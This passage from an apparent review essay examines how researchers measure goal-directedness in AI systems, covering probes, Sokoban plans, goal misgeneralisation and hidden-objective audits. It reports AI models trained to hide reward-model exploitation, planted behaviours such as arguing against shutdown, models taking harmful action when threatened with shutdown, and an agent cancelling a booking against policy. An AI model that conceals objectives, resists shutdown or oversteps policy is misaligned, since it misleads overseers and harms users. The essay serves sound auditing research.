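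Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it included an explanation of how keys open doors even for grids without a door.

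The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began its written reasoning. They trained a probe to use these activations and a cell's coordinates to classify the cell as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time. It nearly always found the goal and usually found the agent, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal or the agent, and it often missed walls. Its best estimate of either position was off by less than two steps on average, even in the largest grids.

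On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe scored 39% and the nonlinear one scored 76%. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the design of the probe could explain much of the gap. A linear probe adds a contribution from the activations to one from the coordinates, so the effect of a coordinate can't depend on the activations. Even if the activations recorded the agent's coordinates perfectly, the probe couldn't mark the agent in the top left of one grid and the bottom right of another.

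The researchers then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the map they had decoded, and on average 82.5% were. Of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, averaged over the grid sizes. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Judging the model by what it appears to believe would help avoid mistaking inability for unwillingness.

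However, the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the decoded map did, with 86.9% of moves optimal in the real grid on average. The reported figures imply that in the smallest grids about 1% of moves were optimal only on the decoded map, while about 9% were optimal only in the real grid. In the largest grids, both figures were about 13%. If the decoded map were an accurate copy of what the model acted on, it should have predicted the moves better than the real grid. The researchers get a better fit when they allow for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as optimal.

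Finally, they tried to change the model's moves by changing its activations. They took pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that different moves were optimal, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but only at the part of the prompt that describes the grid or just before the model answered. The main probe did not read its map from either place. The model can access the grid in the prompt while it reasons, so it may not need the summary the probe found.

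### Beliefs, plans and goals

These results are stronger evidence of something like beliefs than of plans or goals. The model's activations contain rough information about the grid, although nobody has shown that the model acts on that particular copy of it.

To look for plans, Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. The probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but too rarely to show a detailed plan. The map, however, became harder to read after the reasoning. The researchers suggest that the model moves from representing its surroundings to choosing its next step.

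None of this is a direct reading of a goal. The probe finds the position of the square marked G, which a model told to *avoid* that square would also need to represent. The researchers also calculated the best moves by assuming that the model was trying to reach G, as the prompt instructed. A better test would use the same grids with two instructions, one to reach G and one to avoid it, and look for activations that differ between them. If swapping those activations turned approach into avoidance, they would be a good candidate for a representation of the goal. Even then, they might represent a belief about what the user wants rather than the model's own goal.

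### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to identify a network's purpose from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then used linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

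A network's weights determine everything it does, including which task it can do, so the classifier's failure to identify the task comes from how it reads the weights. Running the network on examples of both tasks would show which one it can do. If a network has ten interchangeable units in its middle layer, they can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and the outputs stay the same as long as each unit's connections move with it. A classifier that reads the weights as a plain list treats each order as a different network.

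Probing activations usually avoids this problem. Arghal and colleagues trained and tested their probes on one model, where a given unit has the same role throughout. Xu and Rivera compared copies of one model after further training, so the copies shared most of their structure. The negative result therefore doesn't carry over to probes within a single model. It is a better reason to doubt that a detector built for one network will work on another that was trained separately.

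Weights and activations may also encode different kinds of attitudes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. A standing attitude can persist while inactive, as a mouse may still like cheese while asleep. Researchers could therefore search all of a model's activations and miss a standing goal that none of the test inputs activates.

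### The same goal in different machinery

Rajcic and Søgaard attribute their result to *multiple realisability*, the idea that very different internal arrangements can amount to having the same goal. One mouse might find cheese by remembering a route and another by following the smell, and the two need not share any pattern of neurons. A single mouse might also use both methods.

Goals may take different internal forms in different systems, which is a strong objection to looking for one fixed pattern in all of them. Researchers could instead fit a new probe to each model and identify a goal by what it does there. A clock repairer does something similar when finding the part that keeps time, which may be a pendulum, a spring or a quartz crystal, by working out what controls the hands. To compare two models, researchers would need a description of the goal's role that applied to both.

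*Externalism* about goals, the view that what a system aims at depends partly on its surroundings, raises another difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Someone who could read its brain perfectly might find references to yellow things but none to cheese.

Chalmers offers three replies. Researchers can include facts about the system's surroundings in what they interpret, for instance that the yellow things in this mouse's life have been cheese. They can restrict themselves to *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the system. Or they can compromise, using the facts they have and a description such as "the yellow thing around here" where facts are missing. The narrow reading may be better for prediction, because a mouse that wants yellow things will also run to a yellow sponge.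 Whether the mouse's goal is cheese then depends on which kind of content people mean.

### Wanting, believing and supposing

Chalmers's wider project, *propositional interpretability*, aims to explain a system by its attitudes (such as belief and desire) to propositions (such as "there has been an earthquake"). Finding that a system is representing an earthquake isn't enough, because believing that one has happened is very different from aiming to cause one. His long-term ambition is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes over time. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. To avoid disputes about minds, he allows generalised attitudes that even a thermostat could have.

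Existing methods do better with beliefs than with goals. Researchers can train a probe to read the position on a game board because they know the true position. They don't have that information about a model's goals, and Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals without it. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into many features without anyone labelling them first. One feature in an Anthropic model responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly. This links the feature to the bridge, but doesn't show that it represents a desire. A model's written reasoning sometimes states goals in plain words, but it can be inaccurate about why the model acted.

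Philosophical theories of mental content might help identify what to look for. According to Chalmers, most of them appeal to *information* (what a state correlates with) or *use* (what it causes). Probes rely on information, but goals seem to depend more on use. One principle about use is roughly that a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. By this principle, the mouse that always walks to the cheese wants it, and the anti-rational mouse can't exist. Chalmers thinks some version of the principle is part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. He can therefore rule out the anti-rational mouse by definition, but more recordings wouldn't persuade someone who rejects that definition.

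### Plans that steer the player

Better causal evidence comes from smaller networks that play games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls and onto target squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without an explicit model of how the game works. They used probes of its internal states to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

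They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. When the choice was where to walk, the network took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. Random alterations of similar size had this effect about 30% of the time. When the choice was where to push a box, the targeted alterations worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones. So the network acts on the plan it contains, which the maze study couldn't establish for its language model.

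Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan in a network of the same design without using probes. They identified groups of units, which they call *path channels*, that become active on the squares where a box or the player will move in a given direction. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the 37 other channels reduced the share by 10.5%. Altering the path channels for the player's own movement changed its next move as intended 53% of the time, compared with 21% for alterations based on probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

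The researchers also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately. Multiple realisability is therefore less of a problem here than it could have been, at least for networks with the same design and training.

A plan inside a system may control its behaviour only partly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, without its usual search program, and worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, that move was the winning one at a middle layer but a different one by the final layer. The network still looked ahead normally in these puzzles, and the future moves of the winning line still affected its calculations, but its last layers increasingly favoured safe moves over sacrifices and attacks. When the researchers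 steered it away from safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

### Which state is the goal?

Even with this much detail about the Sokoban network, there are several candidates for its goal: the units that mark the target squares, the path channels that hold its plan, and the mechanism that chooses the stronger of two competing paths. Taufeeque and colleagues think the strength of a path works somewhat like a value. They also describe the network as the first clear example of an agent that learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning.

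But Taufeeque and colleagues didn't find one of the network's apparent preferences represented as a value anywhere they looked. The network lost 0.1 points for each step in training, and it usually takes shorter routes, yet the path channels don't encode a route's length. The network extends its plan a few squares at a time from both the box and the target, so a short route tends to join up first and be chosen. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the network choose the longer of two routes. The network has a goal of saving steps if a goal can be a regular tendency of the whole process, but not if a goal has to be an internal state that represents an outcome. A probe for a representation of route length would not detect that tendency.

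Two people could also agree about every activation and experiment involving the chess network and still attribute different goals to it. Besides choosing moves, the network estimates each side's chances of winning. In 97% of the puzzles in which it dropped the winning move, it rated the position that move led to higher than the one it actually reached. Someone who identifies the network's goal with these estimates would say that its goal is to win and that it fails to act accordingly, while someone who identifies the goal with whatever finally decides the move would say that, in these positions, its goal is to play safe.

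Researchers need a theory of which internal states count as goals before they can train a probe to find them. Some try to avoid this requirement by training a model to have a known goal and checking whether their methods recover it.

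## Can known goals or human judgement stand in for ground truth?

Developers can give a model a goal by stating it in the prompt, rewarding it during training, or planting it in a finished model. They then seem to know the goal, which others would have to guess, so they could ask someone who doesn't know it to find it and check the answer. If nobody chose a system's goals, researchers can still ask people whether it seems to have any.

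GD treats what the user asked for in the prompt as the model's goal. But the model may pursue something else, as Arghal and colleagues' model did when it fetched a useless key. It may also apply an instruction too widely. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to give small language models harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up. Even after the researchers reworked the prompts, the quirks appeared in up to 12.5% of a model's answers on unrelated subjects, compared with at most 1% for models trained to have them.

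Changing the prompt is still a good way to check whether a method responds to instructions. Suppose one copy of a travel assistant is told to save money, another is told to save time, and they book different flights. A method that attributes the same goal to both has missed a real difference, but if it tells them apart, it may only be detecting what each copy believes its user wants.

### A coin at the end of the level

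A training reward can be misleading evidence of a model's goal, although it seems better than a prompt because training changes the model until it earns the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right during training, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the character usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

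In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. For example, a simulated mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was put elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Another program, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

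"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so the reward did not favour either. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the character went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the character to find them anywhere.

Anyone who used the reward as ground truth would have labelled the original network a coin-seeker and marked a method wrong for correctly reporting "it goes right". Xu and Rivera's classifiers are open to the same mistake because their labels came from training.

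Moving the coin didn't fully identify the goal either, because the character might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with a wall that the character could pass through. It reached this wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the network's moves fitted the goal of going right and its estimates fitted the goal of reaching the wall, although it had been rewarded for reaching the coin.

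Researchers can learn from a reward what training selected for in the situations it included. They can also use the reward to guess which other goals would have earned the same points, and so which experiments to run. But they based the label "goes right" on those experiments rather than on the reward.

### Hiding a goal for others to find

Researchers can try to get a more dependable label by training a model to have an unusual goal they have chosen. They call the result a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. The usual reason for doing this, given in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), is that "ground truth is often unknown" when misalignment arises naturally.

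In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in *reward models*, the programs that developers often use to score a chatbot's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed.

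People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator and gave it 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The investigator questioned a model, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

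The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many different openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the target's activations were less useful. Success also depended heavily on how the developers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of target and 22.2% on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours.

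### Has the model learned a goal?

These success rates are meaningful only if the planted behaviour is really there. Sheshadri and colleagues checked by putting each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring its behaviour out, and having another language model rate the answers. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Many also admitted to it readily until the researchers trained them not to, which Sheshadri and colleagues take as further evidence that the training had worked. That evidence is weaker for the half of the models that were trained on thousands of documents describing their behaviour, because they may just have been repeating those documents.

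These checks show that a model behaves in a certain way, but not that it has a goal. Two of the 14 behaviours, growing peppier as a conversation goes on and always flattering the user, could easily be habits. A devaluation test could help tell whether they are, for instance by letting the flattering model learn that this user finds praise insulting. But the correct answer in the audit is "flattery" whether the model wants to please people or praises them automatically, so a method could get full marks without distinguishing a goal from a habit.

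Marks and colleagues had a better check. They taught their model about many errors that reward models make, but trained it to exploit only some of them. The model also exploited others, which is hard to explain as a set of separately trained habits.

A planted model can also have defects that the usual check doesn't reveal. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared what 11 earlier projects had measured. All reported how often their models showed the intended behaviour, but only four fully reported whether the models had kept their general knowledge. Two models trained to believe false facts about baking cakes each showed the behaviour 71% of the time, but one could still hold a normal conversation while the other kept repeating itself. Wang and colleagues also recommend testing models without the intended trigger, to check that they don't show the behaviour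 all the time.

Researchers studying hidden abilities also need to check that the model had the ability in the first place. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) tests models trained to miss hard vulnerabilities on purpose while still finding easy ones. Many of the models did this, but none could reliably describe the hard vulnerabilities they were supposed to be hiding, partly because the original model couldn't reliably find them either.

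### Planted goals and natural ones

Training a model on a narrow set of examples may leave traces that a naturally acquired goal would not, even if the model has learned the intended goal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such traces in a study of 33 models trained this way by comparing each model's activations with those of the model it was made from. An auditor investigating a naturally acquired goal may have no earlier version to compare with.

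Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three quirks, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to look for the quirks. Its success varied widely between training methods. One method mixed the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a quirk might arise by itself. The oracle nearly always did worst or second worst on models trained this way.

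They also trained 96 new models on answers written by the quirky models. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models, but only 16.3% of the time in the ones that had learned it from those answers.

These results suggest that planted goals are easier to find than natural ones, but damage to the planted models can make their goals harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the Lottery models with a method that translates activations into words. The quirk tended to be easier to read in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A method's score on planted models may therefore overestimate or underestimate how well it would find natural goals, and nobody knows which training method produces goals most like natural ones.

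### Which goal, or any goal?

Planted goals can test whether a method finds *which* goal a system has, but they are much less useful for testing whether the method can tell that a system has a goal at all. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so an investigator that always reports one is always right that one exists, and the scoring doesn't penalise it for nine wrong guesses out of ten. One of the tools altered a model's activations to make it more honest. The altered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, but the scoring penalised this only when it distracted the investigator from the right answer.

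Adding models without the planted behaviour would help. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of its five models with planted behaviours with a control. For example, one model argues against shutting down AI systems, and its control was trained on the same questions but with well-behaved answers. An investigator who reports the same behaviour in both models has clearly made a mistake.

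But these controls lack one particular behaviour, not goals in general. A control will still plan a holiday if asked. Dennett would say that it wants to be helpful, if assuming so predicts its behaviour well. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that neither the control nor the model that argues against shutdown has goals of its own, because neither maintains itself. Even a method that sorted all ten models perfectly would give neither side a reason to change its mind.

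So planted goals cannot decide between definitions of goal-directedness. A method's accuracy shows only how well it follows the definition behind the labels.

### Triangles with motives

Human judgement seems to avoid this problem, because people can recognise purposeful behaviour without defining it. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle moved around a rectangle with a door, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described living things, usually people. The exception described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end.

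A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people. Of these, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the circle had gone into the house out of fear or for protection. They agreed less about why the triangles fought. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman, and 11 blamed the large triangle's character. One saw an angry mother whose children had come home late. When 44 other students watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied more.

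The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film were pieces of cardboard that the experimenters moved between exposures, so nearly everyone attributed motives to things that had none. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movements produced this impression, not whether it was correct. Their results show that observers can agree closely about a goal that the objects don't have.

This matters for checking behavioural measures against people's opinions. Orseau and colleagues say it would be informative to see how far their agent and device probabilities match human judgements. But a score based on the shapes' paths might well match the students' judgement that the large triangle was chasing the circle, because the experimenters moved the triangle as a pursuer would move. That match would show that the students' judgement and the score depend on similar patterns, not that either can detect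 a goal behind them.

### Sixty entities in order

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked scientists, all of whom had or were studying for a PhD, to rank 60 entities. These included machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five scientists ranked them by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew his hypothesis that smarter entities are less coherent.

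The average rankings supported the hypothesis for living creatures, organisations and machine learning models. The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their judgements of coherence differed "wildly". Sohl-Dickstein says this should make people suspicious of what the question measured, and describes the exercise as a pilot.

The question's wording probably contributed. It covered how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A sea anemone rarely undermines itself, partly because it does so little, but that isn't evidence of consistent goals. If one rater thought mostly about self-sabotage and another about utility functions, the average of their rankings wouldn't measure either one. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that people may rank a crow below a sea anemone because they understand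 fewer of the crow's actions. The ranking would then partly measure the raters' understanding.

People's views of the same AI also change with how it is presented. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch no video or one of three short ones. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, which correspond roughly to Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, including intentions. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The effect appeared again nine months later in a study of 604 people.

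The difference is small, but a video of less than five minutes produced it. In another experiment, *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants encouraged to see a mind in an AI rated its agency at 3.50 on average, compared with 2.76 for the others. Familiarity may matter too. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a survey in which most of a representative American sample attributed some degree of experience to ChatGPT, and more frequent users attributed more. Human judgements that depend on what people have just watched are a poor ground truth for checking a measure of goal-directedness.

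Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the AI instead. Their participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts and rated how far it had caused the harm, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 62 when the user had told the AI to do the hacking, 80 when the user had only asked for money and the AI chose the method, and 78 when the AI had also chosen its own goal of gaining influence. Participants gave the AI a higher rating when it chose the method, but its also choosing the goal made no significant difference, so judgements of responsibility are a poor substitute for judgements about goals.

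Averages like these hide a good deal of disagreement. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, of 50 people, the ratings of the AI had a standard deviation of 24 points. Some studies report a reliability figure that can be mistaken for agreement between participants. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* gives a reliability of 0.86 for five questions about a chatbot's agency, such as whether it completed its responses intentionally. This means that participants who attributed agency to the chatbot on one question tended to do so on the others. The figure would be very high even if half the participants were sure that the chatbot had intentions and the other half were sure that it didn't.

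Human judgement can calibrate a measure of how purposeful a system *looks*, which is useful for predicting whom people will trust or blame. If Timaite and Castelle are right that agency is a status people assign, these judgements are close to ground truth. On the other accounts of agency, they are a starting point, as the sense of touch was for measuring temperature.

### What clear cases can rule out

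The best reply to these objections is that researchers don't need to settle every case to reject a bad measure. Before there was a theory of heat, people could have rejected a thermometer that read higher in ice than in boiling water. Similarly, a measure that scores a rock as more goal-directed than a person saving for a house must be wrong, whichever definition of agency is right.

Such cases do rule out some measures. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a rock is extremely coherent by Hägele and colleagues' measure, because it never varies. Low error-incoherence therefore can't be enough to make something goal-directed.

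Langosco and colleagues tried Orseau and colleagues' method on cases whose answers they thought were clear. They considered a program that had learned to get from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal in a small maze, and three ways it might behave when something moved:

| What the program does | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 0.9999 |
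| Has memorised one route and gets stuck when it starts elsewhere | 0.07 |

The method passed, because it classified the second program as goal-directed, even though its goal was the wrong one, and the third as not goal-directed. But all three programs would have behaved identically in the original maze, and that behaviour also scored 0.9999, so the method gave the right answer about the memorised route only after the researchers moved the start.

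It can be hard to tell whether a negative case is really negative. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) trained models on harmless examples of aesthetic or scatological preferences, then used a standard test for broad misalignment. The test counted 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that trained on deliberately harmful code. The test may flag models after almost any unusual training. The paper favours another explanation, that harmless training can really cause misalignment. If so, the models weren't negative examples, and using them to judge the test would first require an independent way to recognise misalignment.

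People agree about whether a system is goal-directed in only a few cases. Suppose a measure has to sort ten systems into those with goals and those without, and people agree about three of them. There are 1,024 ways to sort the ten, and 128 of them match the agreed answers for those three. Those 128 include every possible combination of verdicts on the other seven, so if a language model is among the seven, the three clear cases don't directly determine how to classify it.

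A measure that passes might also be responding to the wrong thing. A rock and a person differ in almost every way, so even a test for a nervous system would separate them. To find out what a measure responds to, researchers need pairs that differ in only one way, such as a working thermostat and a broken one, or a program that can find its way and one that has memorised a route. But people who agree about the rock and the person disagree about these pairs. Barandiaran and colleagues, for example, would say that none of these thermostats or programs is an agent.

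## What can a measurement claim while definitions disagree?

People who disagree about whether a maze-running program is an agent can still calculate a goal-directedness score for it, but their disagreement matters when someone interprets the score.

Suppose the two researchers who disagreed about the mouse now test a travel assistant. The one who cares about prediction sends it 100 requests for cheap flights and finds that "it is trying to save the user money" predicts every booking. Her colleague wants to know whether the assistant would act differently if its actions had different effects. He changes the booking site so that the button that sorted flights by price now sorts them by departure time, and he relabels the button. The assistant still presses it and books the first flight on the list.

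The researchers set different tasks because their definitions differ, so their scores summarise different behaviour. Testing more requests or counting more carefully won't bring the scores together. Yet the results are compatible. The assistant books cheap flights under normal conditions but doesn't adjust when its method stops finding them. The researchers contradict each other only if one concludes that the assistant is goal-directed and the other concludes that it isn't.

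Ordinary faults in the later steps weaken the measurement further, and Caban offers a rule of thumb for combining them. If the choice of tasks preserves 70% of what a test should measure, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, the final score preserves at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%. Caban couldn't estimate the grading figure for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined. The calculation also leaves out the definition, which comes before the choice of tasks. The two researchers would give that factor different values.

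### Repeatable, predictive, or about goals

The least ambitious claim is that a score is repeatable, meaning that measuring the same system again under the same conditions gives about the same number. Researchers can test this without agreeing on what goals are, by repeating runs, using several raters, and changing the wording in ways that shouldn't affect the score. They also have to correct for chance, because two raters who each pass 90% of attempts at random will agree 82% of the time. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for this.

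A researcher might also claim that a score predicts what a system will do in situations not used to calculate it. To support this, she has to fix the score before testing the system and show that it predicts better than something simpler, such as general ability. She also has to say which behaviour it predicts. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted to language models predicted 94% of held-out choices, but did not predict which outcomes the models would work harder for.

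The claim that a system has goals also requires a definition, a reason to accept that definition, and evidence against other explanations of the score, such as habit or obedience. Devaluation studies supply some of that evidence, but readers will differ over how much is enough. Somebody who accepts Dennett's view may need only successful predictions across a wide variety of situations, while somebody who accepts Davidson's will also want to know what caused the behaviour.

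### Nineteen studies, graded

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* gives an idea of how current research fares. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI system escape human control, including agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. Some studies bear on several properties, which makes 25 pairs of a study and a property. Three raters graded each pair on construct validity, on content validity (whether the test covers all the important parts of the property) and on external validity (whether the findings carry over to real use). The majority grades were:

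| | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity | 0 | 24 | 1 |

A study earned "insufficient" for construct validity if, for example, its results could equally well reflect a different property, or if it ignored an obvious alternative explanation, such as the model having memorised the answers. Any "insufficient" grade made the evidence "speculative". Mostly cautious grades made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the findings supported the property or counted against it. Of the 25 pairs, 16 were weakly plausible, four were weakly implausible and four were speculative. The remaining pair was strong evidence against situational awareness. These labels describe the quality of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean "unlikely".

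Only three of the studies concerned agency, which the assessment defines as acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, using tools and pursuing goals. Two were weakly plausible and one was speculative. Two of the three came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and measured which tasks models could complete by themselves. Their results are mainly evidence of ability, which GD tries to remove from the score. Neither MEG nor GD was among the 19 studies.

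Some studies received different grades for different properties, so a study's validity can only be judged for a particular claim. Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in scenarios where they faced being shut down. The raters judged the experiment's construct validity reasonable for agency but called for caution about self-preservation, because the models sometimes reasoned about the organisation's interests rather than their own, and because harmful action was the only way to protect the goal. For strategic deception, the three raters each gave the experiment a different grade.

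The raters' agreement shows how hard such judgements are. They were unanimous on 60% of the 75 grades. Any two of them agreed about 73% of the time, but raters who assigned grades at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 64% of the time. The usual correction for chance gives (0.73 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.24 using unrounded figures, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another statistic, designed for cases where one grade is very common, gives 0.67. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, but even small differences matter here, because the evidence for agency would drop to speculative under stricter grading and rise to highly plausible under more generous grading.

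The assessment omits agreement with an accepted measure, a standard kind of validity, because no accepted measure of these properties exists. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, so the grades are for models that developers have since replaced.

### One word, several kinds of success

Even "success" can mean different things to different evaluators. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) scored 2,160 conversations between AI agents and simulated airline and shop customers, from a test called tau2-bench, in several ways. One method compares the final database with the correct one. Another has a language model, the "judge", read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded. A third, much simpler method checks only whether the agent changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise.

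In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway. The agent failed the database comparison, but the judge passed it after reading a polite, smooth conversation.

The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a conversation twice, but it agreed with the database comparison only 56.2% of the time. To see which was right, two people labelled 120 conversations without seeing any of the automatic verdicts. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing data. The table gives the estimated agreement with their labels over all the conversations:

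| Method | Task | Policy | Changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Language model judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Was a change expected, and did one occur? | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

Im concludes that the methods are "separate instruments measuring different properties". This is plausible for the database comparison, which did well on the task but no better than a constant "yes" on policy. The judge's results have a simpler explanation. Its verdicts were highly repeatable mainly because it passed about 96% of all the conversations. A judge that passed every conversation would agree with itself 100% of the time and with the database comparison 53.4% of the time, and this judge's figures were close to those.

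A stronger judge helped, but not reliably. The humans had found 11 conversations in which the agent made a forbidden change. The original judge passed all 11, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed six. When Sol also received the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the humans thought entirely correct. People also found policy compliance hard to judge. The two annotators, one of whom was Im, agreed on 84% of their task labels but only 74% of their policy labels, even after meeting to clarify what "compliant" meant.

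The method used to count successes would affect a goal-directedness (GD) score. Suppose the agents could have handled every request correctly, and an agent acting at random would have handled none. GD would then be 0.53 using the database comparison and 0.96 using the judge.

### What a system does when nobody asks

Repeatability is also the first problem for the scale in *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026), published in July. The scale measures how far a system directs itself by grading seven characteristics from 0 to 5, including memory between sessions, social initiative and the formation of goals. Each characteristic gets one grade for when the system is in use and another for when it is idle. To get a 4 while idle, a system has to pass the *Idle-Gap Test*. The rater removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, or imagines doing so, and asks whether the system would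 still do something that comes from its own internal state.

| System | Average while in use | Average while idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
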